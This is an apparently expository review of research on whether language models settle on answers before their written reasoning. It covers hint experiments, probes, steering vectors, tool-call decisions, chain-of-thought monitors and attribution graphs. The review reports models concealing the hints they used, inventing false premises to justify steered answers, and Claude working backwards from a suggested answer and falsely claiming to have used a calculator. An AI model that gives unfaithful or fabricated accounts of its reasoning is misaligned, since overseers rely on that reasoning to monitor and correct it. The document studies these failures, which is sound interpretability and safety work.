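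A user's opinion can take effect earlier. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that the sentences that committed a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a user's wrong answer clustered in the first 5 to 15% of its reasoning. These sentences often contained the word "user", whereas the transplant studies used only reasoning that never mentioned the cue. Hints that a model discusses may therefore take effect at a different point in its reasoning than hints it doesn't mention.

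*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes for it. With the hint, these become x_h and c_h. If p_h is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = E[p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)]

indirect effect = E[p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)]

Suppose the prompt includes a hint that a professor thinks 9677 is not prime. Without the hint, a model might reason its way to "not prime" 5% of the time. Adding the hint but keeping the reasoning written without it might raise this to 15%, a direct effect of 10 points. Removing the hint but giving the model the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint, which includes an invented factor, might result in 65%, an indirect effect of 60 points.

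In three small models, the professor hint had a clear indirect effect on the answer in every task, acting through reasoning that did not mention the professor. The direct effect, which bypasses the reasoning, was generally larger than the indirect effect when the metadata contained an answer, and generally smaller when black squares marked the favoured options. The reasoning therefore helped to produce the answer in many cases where it would count as unfaithful under a test of whether it disclosed the hint.

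An indirect effect can appear even if the model chose its answer before the reasoning began. If the model settled on "not prime" as soon as it read the hint, and then invented a factor to justify that answer, the invented factor would also mislead a model that had not seen the hint. The transplant experiments have the same limitation. They are good evidence that later reasoning affects the answer, but weaker evidence about when the model chose it.

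The paper also argues that a missing mention may only mean that the explanation is incomplete. From many sampled responses per question, it estimates the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. For Gemma-3-4B, with the professor's opinion as the hint, this chance was close to 90% at k = 16. However, a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses would reach about 89% just from having 16 tries. The automated judge was also unreliable, since only 36% of the responses it marked as mentioning the hint did.

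### When the model needs to reason

A hint such as "the answer is B" requires no calculation, so the model has little reason to write about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths questions that each had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. A model that answered 4,056 had almost certainly used the clue.

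METR examined 21,272 responses with clues that the model could not work out without written reasoning. Only three contained reasoning that plausibly neither acknowledged the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. This standard is looser than requiring the model to acknowledge the clue. In METR's example, a model that claims to have seen 7 + 8 × 2 in a dream and then works it out as 23 would pass. Under the stricter standard, the model often failed to mention even complex clues.

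OpenAI's o3, which saw the question and response but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. These figures may somewhat overstate o3's accuracy. The responses that used clues were to questions the model answering them could not otherwise solve, so o3 could look for a correct answer without a valid solution. METR also wrote an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably.

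Dhoot and Hao found a similar pattern with hints that encode the answer in a small calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0 and B is 1. The rate at which models followed these hints without disclosing it was at most 5 percentage points above the rate without a hint, compared with up to 38 points for simple hints. They caution that a model might be unable to solve a complex hint, or able to solve it but less likely to follow it covertly.

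They then measured how much each model benefited from written reasoning when solving five types of hint. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could solve a multiplication hint without it, but most other models could not. The task required only the remainder of a product after division by 4, which depends on the last two digits of each number. This may be why longer numbers hardly changed the results. Even when models could solve a hint without written reasoning, they often wrote the reasoning out anyway, and they concealed the hint in less than 30% of the cases where they followed it.

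Needing to reason about the question does not guarantee that every influence will appear in the text. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models difficult classification tasks, including medical diagnosis. They compared how often a model reached the correct diagnosis with a particular fact about the patient (p₁) and without it (p₀). The minimum share of correct responses that the fact must have influenced is then

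R = max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If a model is right 50% of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40% when it isn't, R is 20%. The researchers considered the reasoning necessary only if the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% probability when it had to answer without reasoning. Among correct responses that met this condition, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and a clinical attribute at least 24%, with almost no mention of that influence in the reasoning.

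This is the clearest evidence against inferring that a model chose its answer early when its reasoning doesn't mention an influence. Forced answering can underestimate what a model is able to state, but a probability below 1% makes it unlikely that the model had already settled on the diagnosis. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model may need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but then take account of the patient's age or sex in a single forward pass. The text would then include the conversion but not the age or sex. They expect an influence to appear reliably in the text only when the model needs many consecutive forward passes to process that influence itself, as it probably did with METR's complex clues.

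## Internal evidence from before the reasoning starts

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes any reasoning, its activations at the end of the prompt should already reflect that answer. Probes can test this, and steering can test whether the answer depends on the information the probes detect.

### Predicting the answer at the end of the prompt

The five chat models that Cox and colleagues tested came from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the activations at the final colon. In symbols, its direction is the difference between the average activations before "yes" and "no" answers, taken over 500 training questions:

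w = μ_yes − μ_no

They then scored 500 new questions by the cosine similarity between each activation x and this direction:

s = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

The score is 1 if x points exactly along w and −1 if it points the opposite way. The researchers randomized whether "yes" was option A or option B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five models and their average accuracy.

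| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | 0.993–0.998 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.808–0.961 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Deducing the order of three objects | 0.688–0.878 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues expected this, because a model that works out the order in writing has no answer for the probe to read beforehand. But reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probe did much better. The pattern was reversed within logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. The probe's scores are also slightly too high,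 because they come from whichever layer did best on the test questions.

At this position, the activations are the same in every run of a question, so the probe can't separate runs that end differently. An AUC near 1 is therefore possible only if the model's answers to most questions hardly vary, so that M₀, the chance of ending on "yes" given only the prompt, is close to 0 or 1. Resampling could show this without a probe, but the probe also shows that a simple calculation can extract the likely answer from the activations.

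The probe also seems to detect something about how this particular model responds, including its mistakes, and not only the correct answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right when it reasoned, yet the probe's AUC was 0.988. A probe that detected only the correct answer would have mispredicted most of the model's wrong answers.

### Steering towards the opposite answer

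To test for a causal effect, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer by adding a multiple of w to the activations at one layer, at every token after the prompt. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length at right angles to w.

For every model and task, steering along w flipped more answers than steering along random vectors (the control). The control also flipped many answers, often levelling off near 50%, the rate to expect if a disrupted model guesses at random. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, mainly because random vectors disturbed them less.

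The steered reasoning often contained errors that supported the new answer. In one question about sport, a model without steering stated a true premise about the footballer Lionel Messi and correctly judged a sentence implausible. When the researchers steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the same sentence plausible. They call this confabulation, meaning that the model invents a premise that leads to the wrong answer.

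In other cases, which the researchers call non-entailment, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. One question included the premise that limes were the cheapest fruit at a fruit stand, and the task was to judge whether the statement "limes are the cheapest" was plausible. The steered model's output repeated the premise, then concluded that the statement was implausible.

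Many steered responses had both faults. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to classify the responses, then had it relabel a random sample of 200 to check its consistency. It gave the same label 81.5% of the time. It had originally labelled 108 of the 200 as having both faults, 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 5 as sound. Responses with both faults became more common as steering got stronger, so the steering probably also damaged the models' reasoning in general. Some labels are debatable. One response said that telling on people is also known as whistleblowing, and GPT-5-mini counted this as a false premise.

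Cox and colleagues argue that a model whose reasoning had simply broken down would not produce false premises that fit the new answer, and that non-entailment shows the answer changing independently of the written reasoning. However, they acknowledge that the added vector may have pushed the word "yes" or "no" directly, because they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer.

The invented premises have a similar problem. The added vector may have made "basketball" more likely when the model was completing "Lionel Messi is a", and "plausible" then followed from the text. In that case, the false premise would have helped produce the answer rather than being invented to justify an answer already fixed.

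### Decisions to call a tool

Cox and colleagues mostly tested ordinary chat models. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They looked at the decision whether to call a tool, an outside program such as a search engine or a calendar. The questions came from two benchmarks, When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), and included many requests that the available tools could not fulfil.

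Before the models wrote any reasoning, a probe could predict whether they would call a tool. Its AUC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the AUC dropped, but it returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

Up to a fifth of the predictions therefore changed. In some cases the early probe may have been wrong, and in others the reasoning may have reversed a decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip occurs because thinking introduces uncertainty, but the probe reads a single token, and the information may be stored at other tokens. In *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a probe that read one token of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning predicted its final answer with 32% accuracy, compared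 with 88% for a probe that combined many tokens.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then took the average activation before the reasoning in cases where the model went on to call a tool, and subtracted the average in cases where it did not. They added the resulting steering vector to induce tool calls and subtracted it to suppress them. The table shows how often this changed the decision at the greatest strength they tried, on 100 examples per condition.

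| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The GLM figures for the two benchmarks are not directly comparable, because the researchers multiplied the vector by 30 on BFCL and by 12 on When2Call to allow for larger activations. As a control, they steered with a vector for true and false statements from an unrelated logic task, and it changed no decisions. The size of the disturbance alone therefore probably doesn't explain the changed decisions, though the control tested only one other direction, whereas Cox and colleagues drew a new random vector for each question.

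In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model normally replied that it could not play the song. When it was steered towards a tool call, it still wrote in its reasoning that the tool only adjusted the volume, but then wrote that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and made that call.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified how steering had changed each response. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on a label for 58 of the induced calls. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes to justify the call. Of the 27 suppressed calls on which they agreed, 18 mainly showed longer hesitation. In one case, a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the unsteered model searched for one immediately. The steered model deliberated at length over whether the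 tool also needed a state, then asked the user for more details.

"Rationalization" describes the induced tool calls better than the suppressed ones, because a model without a suitable tool has to invent something to justify a call, while a model can avoid a call by finding a reason to doubt.

In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, the unsteered model had written more reasoning on average for the decisions that steering flipped than for those it didn't. When the researchers suppressed Qwen3-4B's tool calls on When2Call, for instance, the unsteered reasoning averaged 537 tokens for decisions that flipped and 208 for those that didn't. Steering may have mostly changed decisions that were already difficult for the model.

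### What the question alone gives away

As with the probes for hint-driven answers, a probe that predicts an answer may be detecting a feature of the question rather than a decision by the model. One of the anachronism questions describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. If modern devices usually lead the model to answer "yes", a probe that detects the iPhone will predict that answer even if the model has not yet compared the dates.

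Cox and colleagues interpreted their directions by converting them into scores for each word in the vocabulary. Some of the top words made no sense, but others fitted the task, such as "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for unacceptable actions. The researchers conclude that the probes detect general concepts that determine the answer in context, not a dedicated representation of "my answer is A". A concept such as "impossible" could be an early verdict on the question, but it could also be part of understanding the question, which the model must do whether or not it has reached a verdict.

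The tool benchmarks contain cues of their own. In the When2Call benchmark (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), 258 of the 3,652 test questions come with no tools. Ross and colleagues also note that in the BFCL questions where no call is appropriate, the tools often have little to do with the request. Esakkiraja and colleagues combined these questions with simple ones that had a suitable tool. A classifier could probably predict many decisions by checking whether the request and the tool descriptions share words. When2Call is less vulnerable to this, because its unanswerable questions are on the same subject as the tools.

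The obvious control is to train a classifier on the text of the prompt and see how much better the activation probe does. Neither Cox and colleagues nor Esakkiraja and colleagues report this control, but *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) does. In that study, Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. The baseline classifier used only the frequencies of words in the prompt.

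| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text of the prompt | 0.631 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations after the reasoning | 0.976 |

Before the reasoning began, the model's activations predicted its decision barely better than the words in the prompt did. The AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning and rose only at the end. By then the model may already have written its decision, so the final AUC does not show how much earlier the decision formed.

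The same method worked well on a version of Qwen3-8B that Mendi and Bent had trained to decide without reasoning. The probe's AUC at the end of the prompt was 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text. The probe could therefore find a decision at that position when the model was about to state one, so the low score for the reasoning model is unlikely to be a failure of the method.

Mendi and Bent also trained a probe to identify which of five kinds of problem the conversation contained, such as a factual error or an undefined term. Before the reasoning, the probe was right 51% of the time, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The model thus represented the kind of problem before a decision was readable. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's accuracy had fallen to 34%.

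The main results, which show almost no early signal, come from three-line conversations. On full conversations, the activations before the reasoning predicted the decision modestly better than the text did.

A word count is also a weak control, because it can't capture the fact that the iPhone did not exist in 1945 unless the training questions contain the same word. A stricter control would train a probe on a different language model that reads the same prompts, and use it to predict the first model's answers. If both probes did equally well, they would probably be detecting something about the question that any capable model would represent. If only the first model's own activations predicted its mistakes, the case for an early judgement would be stronger. This control is worth running because the AUC for Qwen2.5-1.5B on anachronisms was very high and the model made so many mistakes.

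### Information that the model does not use

A model can also represent something relevant to a decision without acting on it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool. At the end of the prompt, these probes reached an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. Yet the models called tools on many tasks they could solve without them. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482.

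The position and AUCs are similar to those in the work by Esakkiraja and colleagues, but here the probe predicts whether a call is needed, which often differs from whether the model makes one. A high AUC before the response is therefore not enough to show that the probe has detected a decision.

Sun and colleagues got the models to use this information by stating it at the start of the response. If the probe predicted that a tool was unnecessary, they prefilled the response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Otherwise, they prefilled a sentence saying that a tool was needed. Tool calls fell by 38% on average, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

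Errors in reasoning may leave a similar trace. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe on activations from the first step of Qwen2.5-3B's solutions to maths problems to predict which solutions would end in a wrong answer. The probe's AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on the text of that step. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the probe's AUC ran from 0.63 to 0.84.

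Some of this signal must arise after the model starts writing. When a model solved the same problem correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others, the probe generally gave the incorrect solutions higher error scores. The activations at the end of the prompt were identical across those runs, so they could not have separated the correct solutions from the incorrect ones.

Yuan and colleagues tried to correct the errors by steering away from the error direction, but accuracy changed by only −6 to +4 points. They also copied activations from correct solutions into new attempts. In the 3-billion-parameter model, blending the two sets of activations equally reduced accuracy to zero. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

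That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. An intervention that makes the output incoherent is a poor test of what the original signal does. Also, on a small set of problems, subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The experiments do show that the direction found by a successful probe may not be useful for steering.

### Steering only before the response

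Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. both computed their steering vectors from activations from before the reasoning began, but added them throughout the response. A vector added to hundreds of tokens can change the reasoning at any of them. Successful steering therefore does not show that the model's state at the end of the prompt determines what happens later.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, made a much narrower change. They wrote pairs of coding requests for Qwen3-8B that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which the verb determined whether the model called a tool. They computed the average difference in activations at the last token of the prompt across 300 pairs, then added or subtracted this vector only at that token and in one layer.

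On 200 new pairs, adding the vector always produced a tool call and subtracting it always prevented one. In long conversations with many tools, the same vector suppressed 37% of calls and induced calls in 70% of the cases where the model would have replied with text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

A text classifier could have predicted every decision in the original pairs from the verb alone, so the activations would not have outperformed a text-only baseline. The steering intervention shows that the activations nevertheless controlled the decision. A claim of early commitment needs both methods, because comparing with a text baseline tests whether the activations predict the decision better than the text does, while steering tests whether they affect it.

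However, Gong and colleagues had turned off the model's thinking, and the first token of the response was the decision, so no reasoning came between the change and the outcome. Their experiment shows that one activation can control a decision the model is about to write, but not whether that control would survive several hundred tokens of reasoning.

Esakkiraja and colleagues compared steering with thinking on and off, applying the vector throughout the response. At the greatest strength, suppression on When2Call changed 49% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with thinking on and 18% with it off. Thinking also raised induced calls from 29% to 62%. If the vector worked only by changing a decision at the end of the prompt, thinking should not have made it so much more effective. The longer response gave the vector more tokens to act on, so much of its effect probably came through the reasoning.

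Cox and colleagues also tried their method on a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. The probe did considerably worse than in the chat models on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, anachronisms, its AUC was still above 0.9, but steering flipped a negligible share of answers compared with the control on all four tasks. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out their answers largely in the written reasoning and depend less on any early leaning.

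Steering may also fail because of the method itself. In gpt-oss-20b, each token passes through only some parts of the network, a design called a mixture of experts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left this model out of their steering experiments because they thought the design needed a different technique. They did probe it, and could predict its tool calls well before the reasoning began. When steering fails to change an answer, that is only weak evidence that the direction has no influence. The same applies to the log-odds experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where steering barely moved the odds.

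### A leaning or a binding decision

Probe scores alone can't show whether a model will keep an early preference regardless of its reasoning or whether contrary reasoning can overturn it. Cox and colleagues found that probes predicted the early answer about equally well for anachronisms and for judgements about acceptable actions, with AUCs of at least 0.988. But in their test with deliberately mistaken reasoning, 52% to 78% of answers flipped on anachronisms and only 10% to 38% on acceptable actions. They describe early answers that later evidence can overturn as "held defeasibly".

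A very small test in *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) supports the same conclusion. In five of six responses that ended on the right answer, the model's activations suggested the wrong one shortly before it stated its answer.

A direct test would change a model's activations only at the end of the prompt, before the model reasons at length. Researchers could push the model towards "prime" or "not prime" as it reads the question about 9677, then supply reasoning that supports one answer or the other without stating it. These invented figures show how often the model would answer "prime" in each case.

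| Early push | Supplied reasoning supports | If the early push is binding | If it creates only a leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | Prime | 98% | 98% |
| Prime | Not prime | 95% | 15% |
| Not prime | Prime | 5% | 85% |
| Not prime | Not prime | 2% | 2% |

In the two middle rows, the early push and the reasoning conflict, so these rows can separate the explanations. The test should include questions that the model initially gets wrong, because a model that keeps a correct answer despite faulty reasoning may have detected the fault.

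Researchers would also need to let the model write its own reasoning after the same push. A leaning could affect the answer by influencing which facts the model recalls and which calculations it tries, and supplying the reasoning prevents this. Suppose a push towards "not prime" usually changes the final answer when the model reasons freely, but rarely does when it is given a correct list of divisions. The early state would then be influencing the answer by shaping the reasoning, and a correct calculation could still overturn it. If the push usually changed the answer in both conditions, the reasoning would have little effect on the answer, and calling it a rationalization would be justified.

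## Internal evidence from while the reasoning is written

Once a model starts writing, its activations depend on both the prompt and the tokens it has sampled. Researchers can then track a predicted answer through the reasoning and compare it with what the text has revealed so far.

### Reading an answer from many tokens at once

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues did this for two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. Probes on single tokens of R1's reasoning did poorly, perhaps because a model doesn't need to store its answer at every token when attention can look it up at earlier ones. The activation at a comma, for example, may hold little more than what R1 needs to predict the next word.

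The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns which tokens to read. In its simplest form, it gives each token i a weight aᵢ based on its activation hᵢ, averages the activations using these weights, and classifies the average z:

aᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

z = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

P(answer) = softmax(Wz + b)

Training adjusts q, W and b. The researchers trained one probe per layer on random-length stretches of reasoning, so that each could predict the final answer at any point. The best probe for R1 was 88% accurate, averaged over all points in the model's responses to MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam.

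The same kind of probe, trained on random labels as a control, had an accuracy of 28%. This control is weak, because no probe could learn from random labels how to predict answers to new questions. Forced answering is a better check because it needs no training, and it also predicted R1's final answers well from the start of the reasoning.

### Easy recall and hard science

The researchers compared the probe and forced answering with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the unfinished reasoning and predicted R1's final answer. They told the monitor not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign of a preference.

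On MMLU-Redux, where most questions require recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate early, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers summarized this difference by measuring how quickly each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning and calculating the gap between those rates.

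| Model and questions | Gap between probe and monitor | Gap between forced answers and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A gap of 0.417 means that the monitor's accuracy rose by about 42 percentage points more than the probe's over the whole response, if the response's length counts as 1 and the monitor improves faster throughout. It does not mean that 41.7% of the reasoning was unnecessary. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would give a gap of 0, so R1's gap of 0.012 on hard questions shows that the two methods improved at about the same rate, not that they were equally accurate. The difference between easy and hard questions is much smaller for GPT-OSS than for R1.

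The monitor's instructions probably widened the gap on easy questions. If the monitor had been free to answer them itself, it could often have predicted R1's choice immediately, because both models would usually know the right answer. The gap measures how long the text takes to reveal a preference, so an outsider might predict the answer sooner. Forced answering is stronger evidence that R1 computed an answer early, because R1 could already state it.

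Model size had a similar effect to difficulty. The researchers ran the probes on smaller models trained on R1's responses. The probes' average accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1. The smallest model's probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model may need to work through several steps to answer a question that a large model can answer from memory.

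Han and colleagues could not reproduce the early signal in the 7-billion-parameter model, where their probe read a window of 64 tokens instead of all the reasoning so far. Just before the reasoning first mentioned an option that the model would not choose, the probe identified that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30%, which was not clearly better than guessing. They do not think this contradicts the results for R1, because the model was smaller and the window shorter. As in their puzzle experiment, the probe mostly detected the option that was about to come up in the text.

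### Predicting success without predicting an answer

A probe can also predict early in the reasoning whether the final answer will be correct. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on 750 easy and 750 hard maths problems. After the first four tokens of reasoning, the probe had an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. A baseline using text length and next-token uncertainty had an AUC of at most 0.59 after eight tokens.

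The probe may mostly have detected how difficult the problem was. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. A rule that predicts success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would be right (85.1% + 67.9%) / 2 = 76.5% of the time, which matches the probe's accuracy. The rule's AUC would be about 0.77. The probe's AUC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it detected more than the difference between the groups. It could still have been detecting smaller differences in difficulty within each group.

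The length limit is another problem, because David stopped each response at 512 tokens and 566 of the 1,500 responses reached that limit. The success rates imply that about 620 responses were wrong, so many of these may have been unfinished. In that case, the probe would partly have predicted which problems need long solutions. The probe's accuracy fell later in the reasoning, which David attributes to selection, since the short responses to easy problems had already ended.

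A model's activations may indicate that it will probably solve a problem before they contain any solution, just as a student can see that 48 × 73 is manageable before working out that it is 3,504. David also used greedy decoding, so the prompt alone had already determined the outcome.

### How the influence of a step changes along the chain

If a model settles on an answer partway through its reasoning, later steps should affect the answer less. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by corrupting one step of a solution, removing everything after it, and measuring how the model's preference for the correct answer changed. Let L be the score of the correct answer's first token minus the score of its strongest rival, divided by a constant that makes different models comparable. The influence of a step is then

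influence = 100 × (L_clean − L_corrupt) / |L_clean|

If corrupting a step lowers L from 4 to 1, the step's influence is 75. A negative value means the model preferred the correct answer more strongly after the corruption. The table gives average values for two of the three tasks.

| Model | School maths problems | Logic questions about made-up categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
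| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

Ye and colleagues call the most influential step the reasoning horizon and place it 70 to 85% of the way through the chain. They report that later steps have little or negative influence. Their detailed results vary more than this range. The horizon was step 5 or 6 of 8 on the maths problems and step 9 or 11 of 12 on a bracket-matching task. On the 16-step logic questions, it was step 11 for Gemma and the last step for the other two models, so those two had no later steps over which influence could decay.

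The high values on maths are hard to reconcile with the idea that the first steps determine the answer and the rest only justify it. However, as the researchers acknowledge, the test removes all later text, so a step can seem unimportant because the steps before it are already enough to give the answer. A late corrupted step may also have a large effect because the model can easily copy its wrong number as the answer, as in Garcia's experiments.

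Gemma answered 99% of the logic questions correctly, and corrupting a step made it more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues interpret this as post-hoc rationalization, but the corruption itself may have contributed to the increase in confidence. Their example changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". If the correct answer to many of the questions was "False", the added negation could have made that answer more likely.

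On the bracket task, a probe correctly predicted the nesting depth from Gemma's activations 82% of the time, yet Gemma got none of the questions right. To find out which information a model uses, researchers have to trace how that information affects the output.

### Tracing a rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is usually inactive and often responds to one recognizable concept, such as Texas.

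For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the next token. They tested the graph by changing the same features in Claude itself. When Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered Sacramento.

The researchers also asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, which helped set up the comparison.

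To test whether Claude had planned the rhyme, the researchers suppressed both sets of features and added one for "green". The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the chosen word 70% of the time, and Claude often changed the rest of the line to fit. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, Claude may not have planned the word, or the method may have missed the plan.

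Another graph covered an answer in which Claude began to comply with a disguised request for bomb-making instructions but refused once it started a new sentence. Features for harmful requests and for the start of a sentence together made "However" more likely. Within the sentence, grammar and consistency with the earlier words strongly constrained what came next. An opening may therefore have the most influence within its own sentence.

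### A calculation worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to compare Claude's written reasoning with the calculation behind it. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it using the square root of 64, which matched its written reasoning. When it needed cos(23423), which it could not calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, although the method could have missed one.

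Then the researchers added a hint that the user had worked out the problem and got 4. The problem's last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed Claude dividing the 4 from the hint by the 5 from the problem to get 0.8, which it then wrote as the value of the cosine. Claude had worked backwards from the suggested answer, but its text presented the calculation in the usual order.

Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 made Claude less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning consistently ended on the new one. On the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion led to some second-guessing, but Claude still reached the correct result. The example is much better evidence of rationalization than a probe score because it shows how the suggested answer determined an earlier step. But that answer came from the prompt, so the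 example does not show Claude choosing its own answer and then defending it.

A correct answer can also come with an inaccurate explanation. Claude answered 36 + 59 with 95 and then wrote that it had added the ones and carried the 1. According to the graph, it had estimated the sum and found its last digit in parallel, then combined the two.

These examples cover very little of what Claude does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases "existence proofs". Even the successful graphs capture only a small part of the computation. They also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't show why Claude attended to the hint.

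### Rhyme planning in open models

Four studies from 2026 looked for similar planning in open models. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters towards a different rhyme by changing the activations at a single token. This worked in all the models when the token was the last word of the first line, but had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B when it was the line break.

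Steering at the last word does not by itself demonstrate a plan, because it may just change the word that the model retrieves from earlier text when it picks a rhyme near the end of the second line. Maar and colleagues therefore also removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model supply a new final word. The new word had the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the remaining words of the second line had helped set up that rhyme.

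*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found less planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model has to choose "an" over "a" before "accountant". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing features for the upcoming noun made "an" less likely, so the planned word affected the word before it.

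In couplets, steering the larger models' rhyme features changed the final rhyme about 40% of the time but did not make the rest of the line fit the new rhyme better. These models usually attended to the first line only near the end of the second, though Qwen3-14B sometimes prepared a short phrase such as "in the night".

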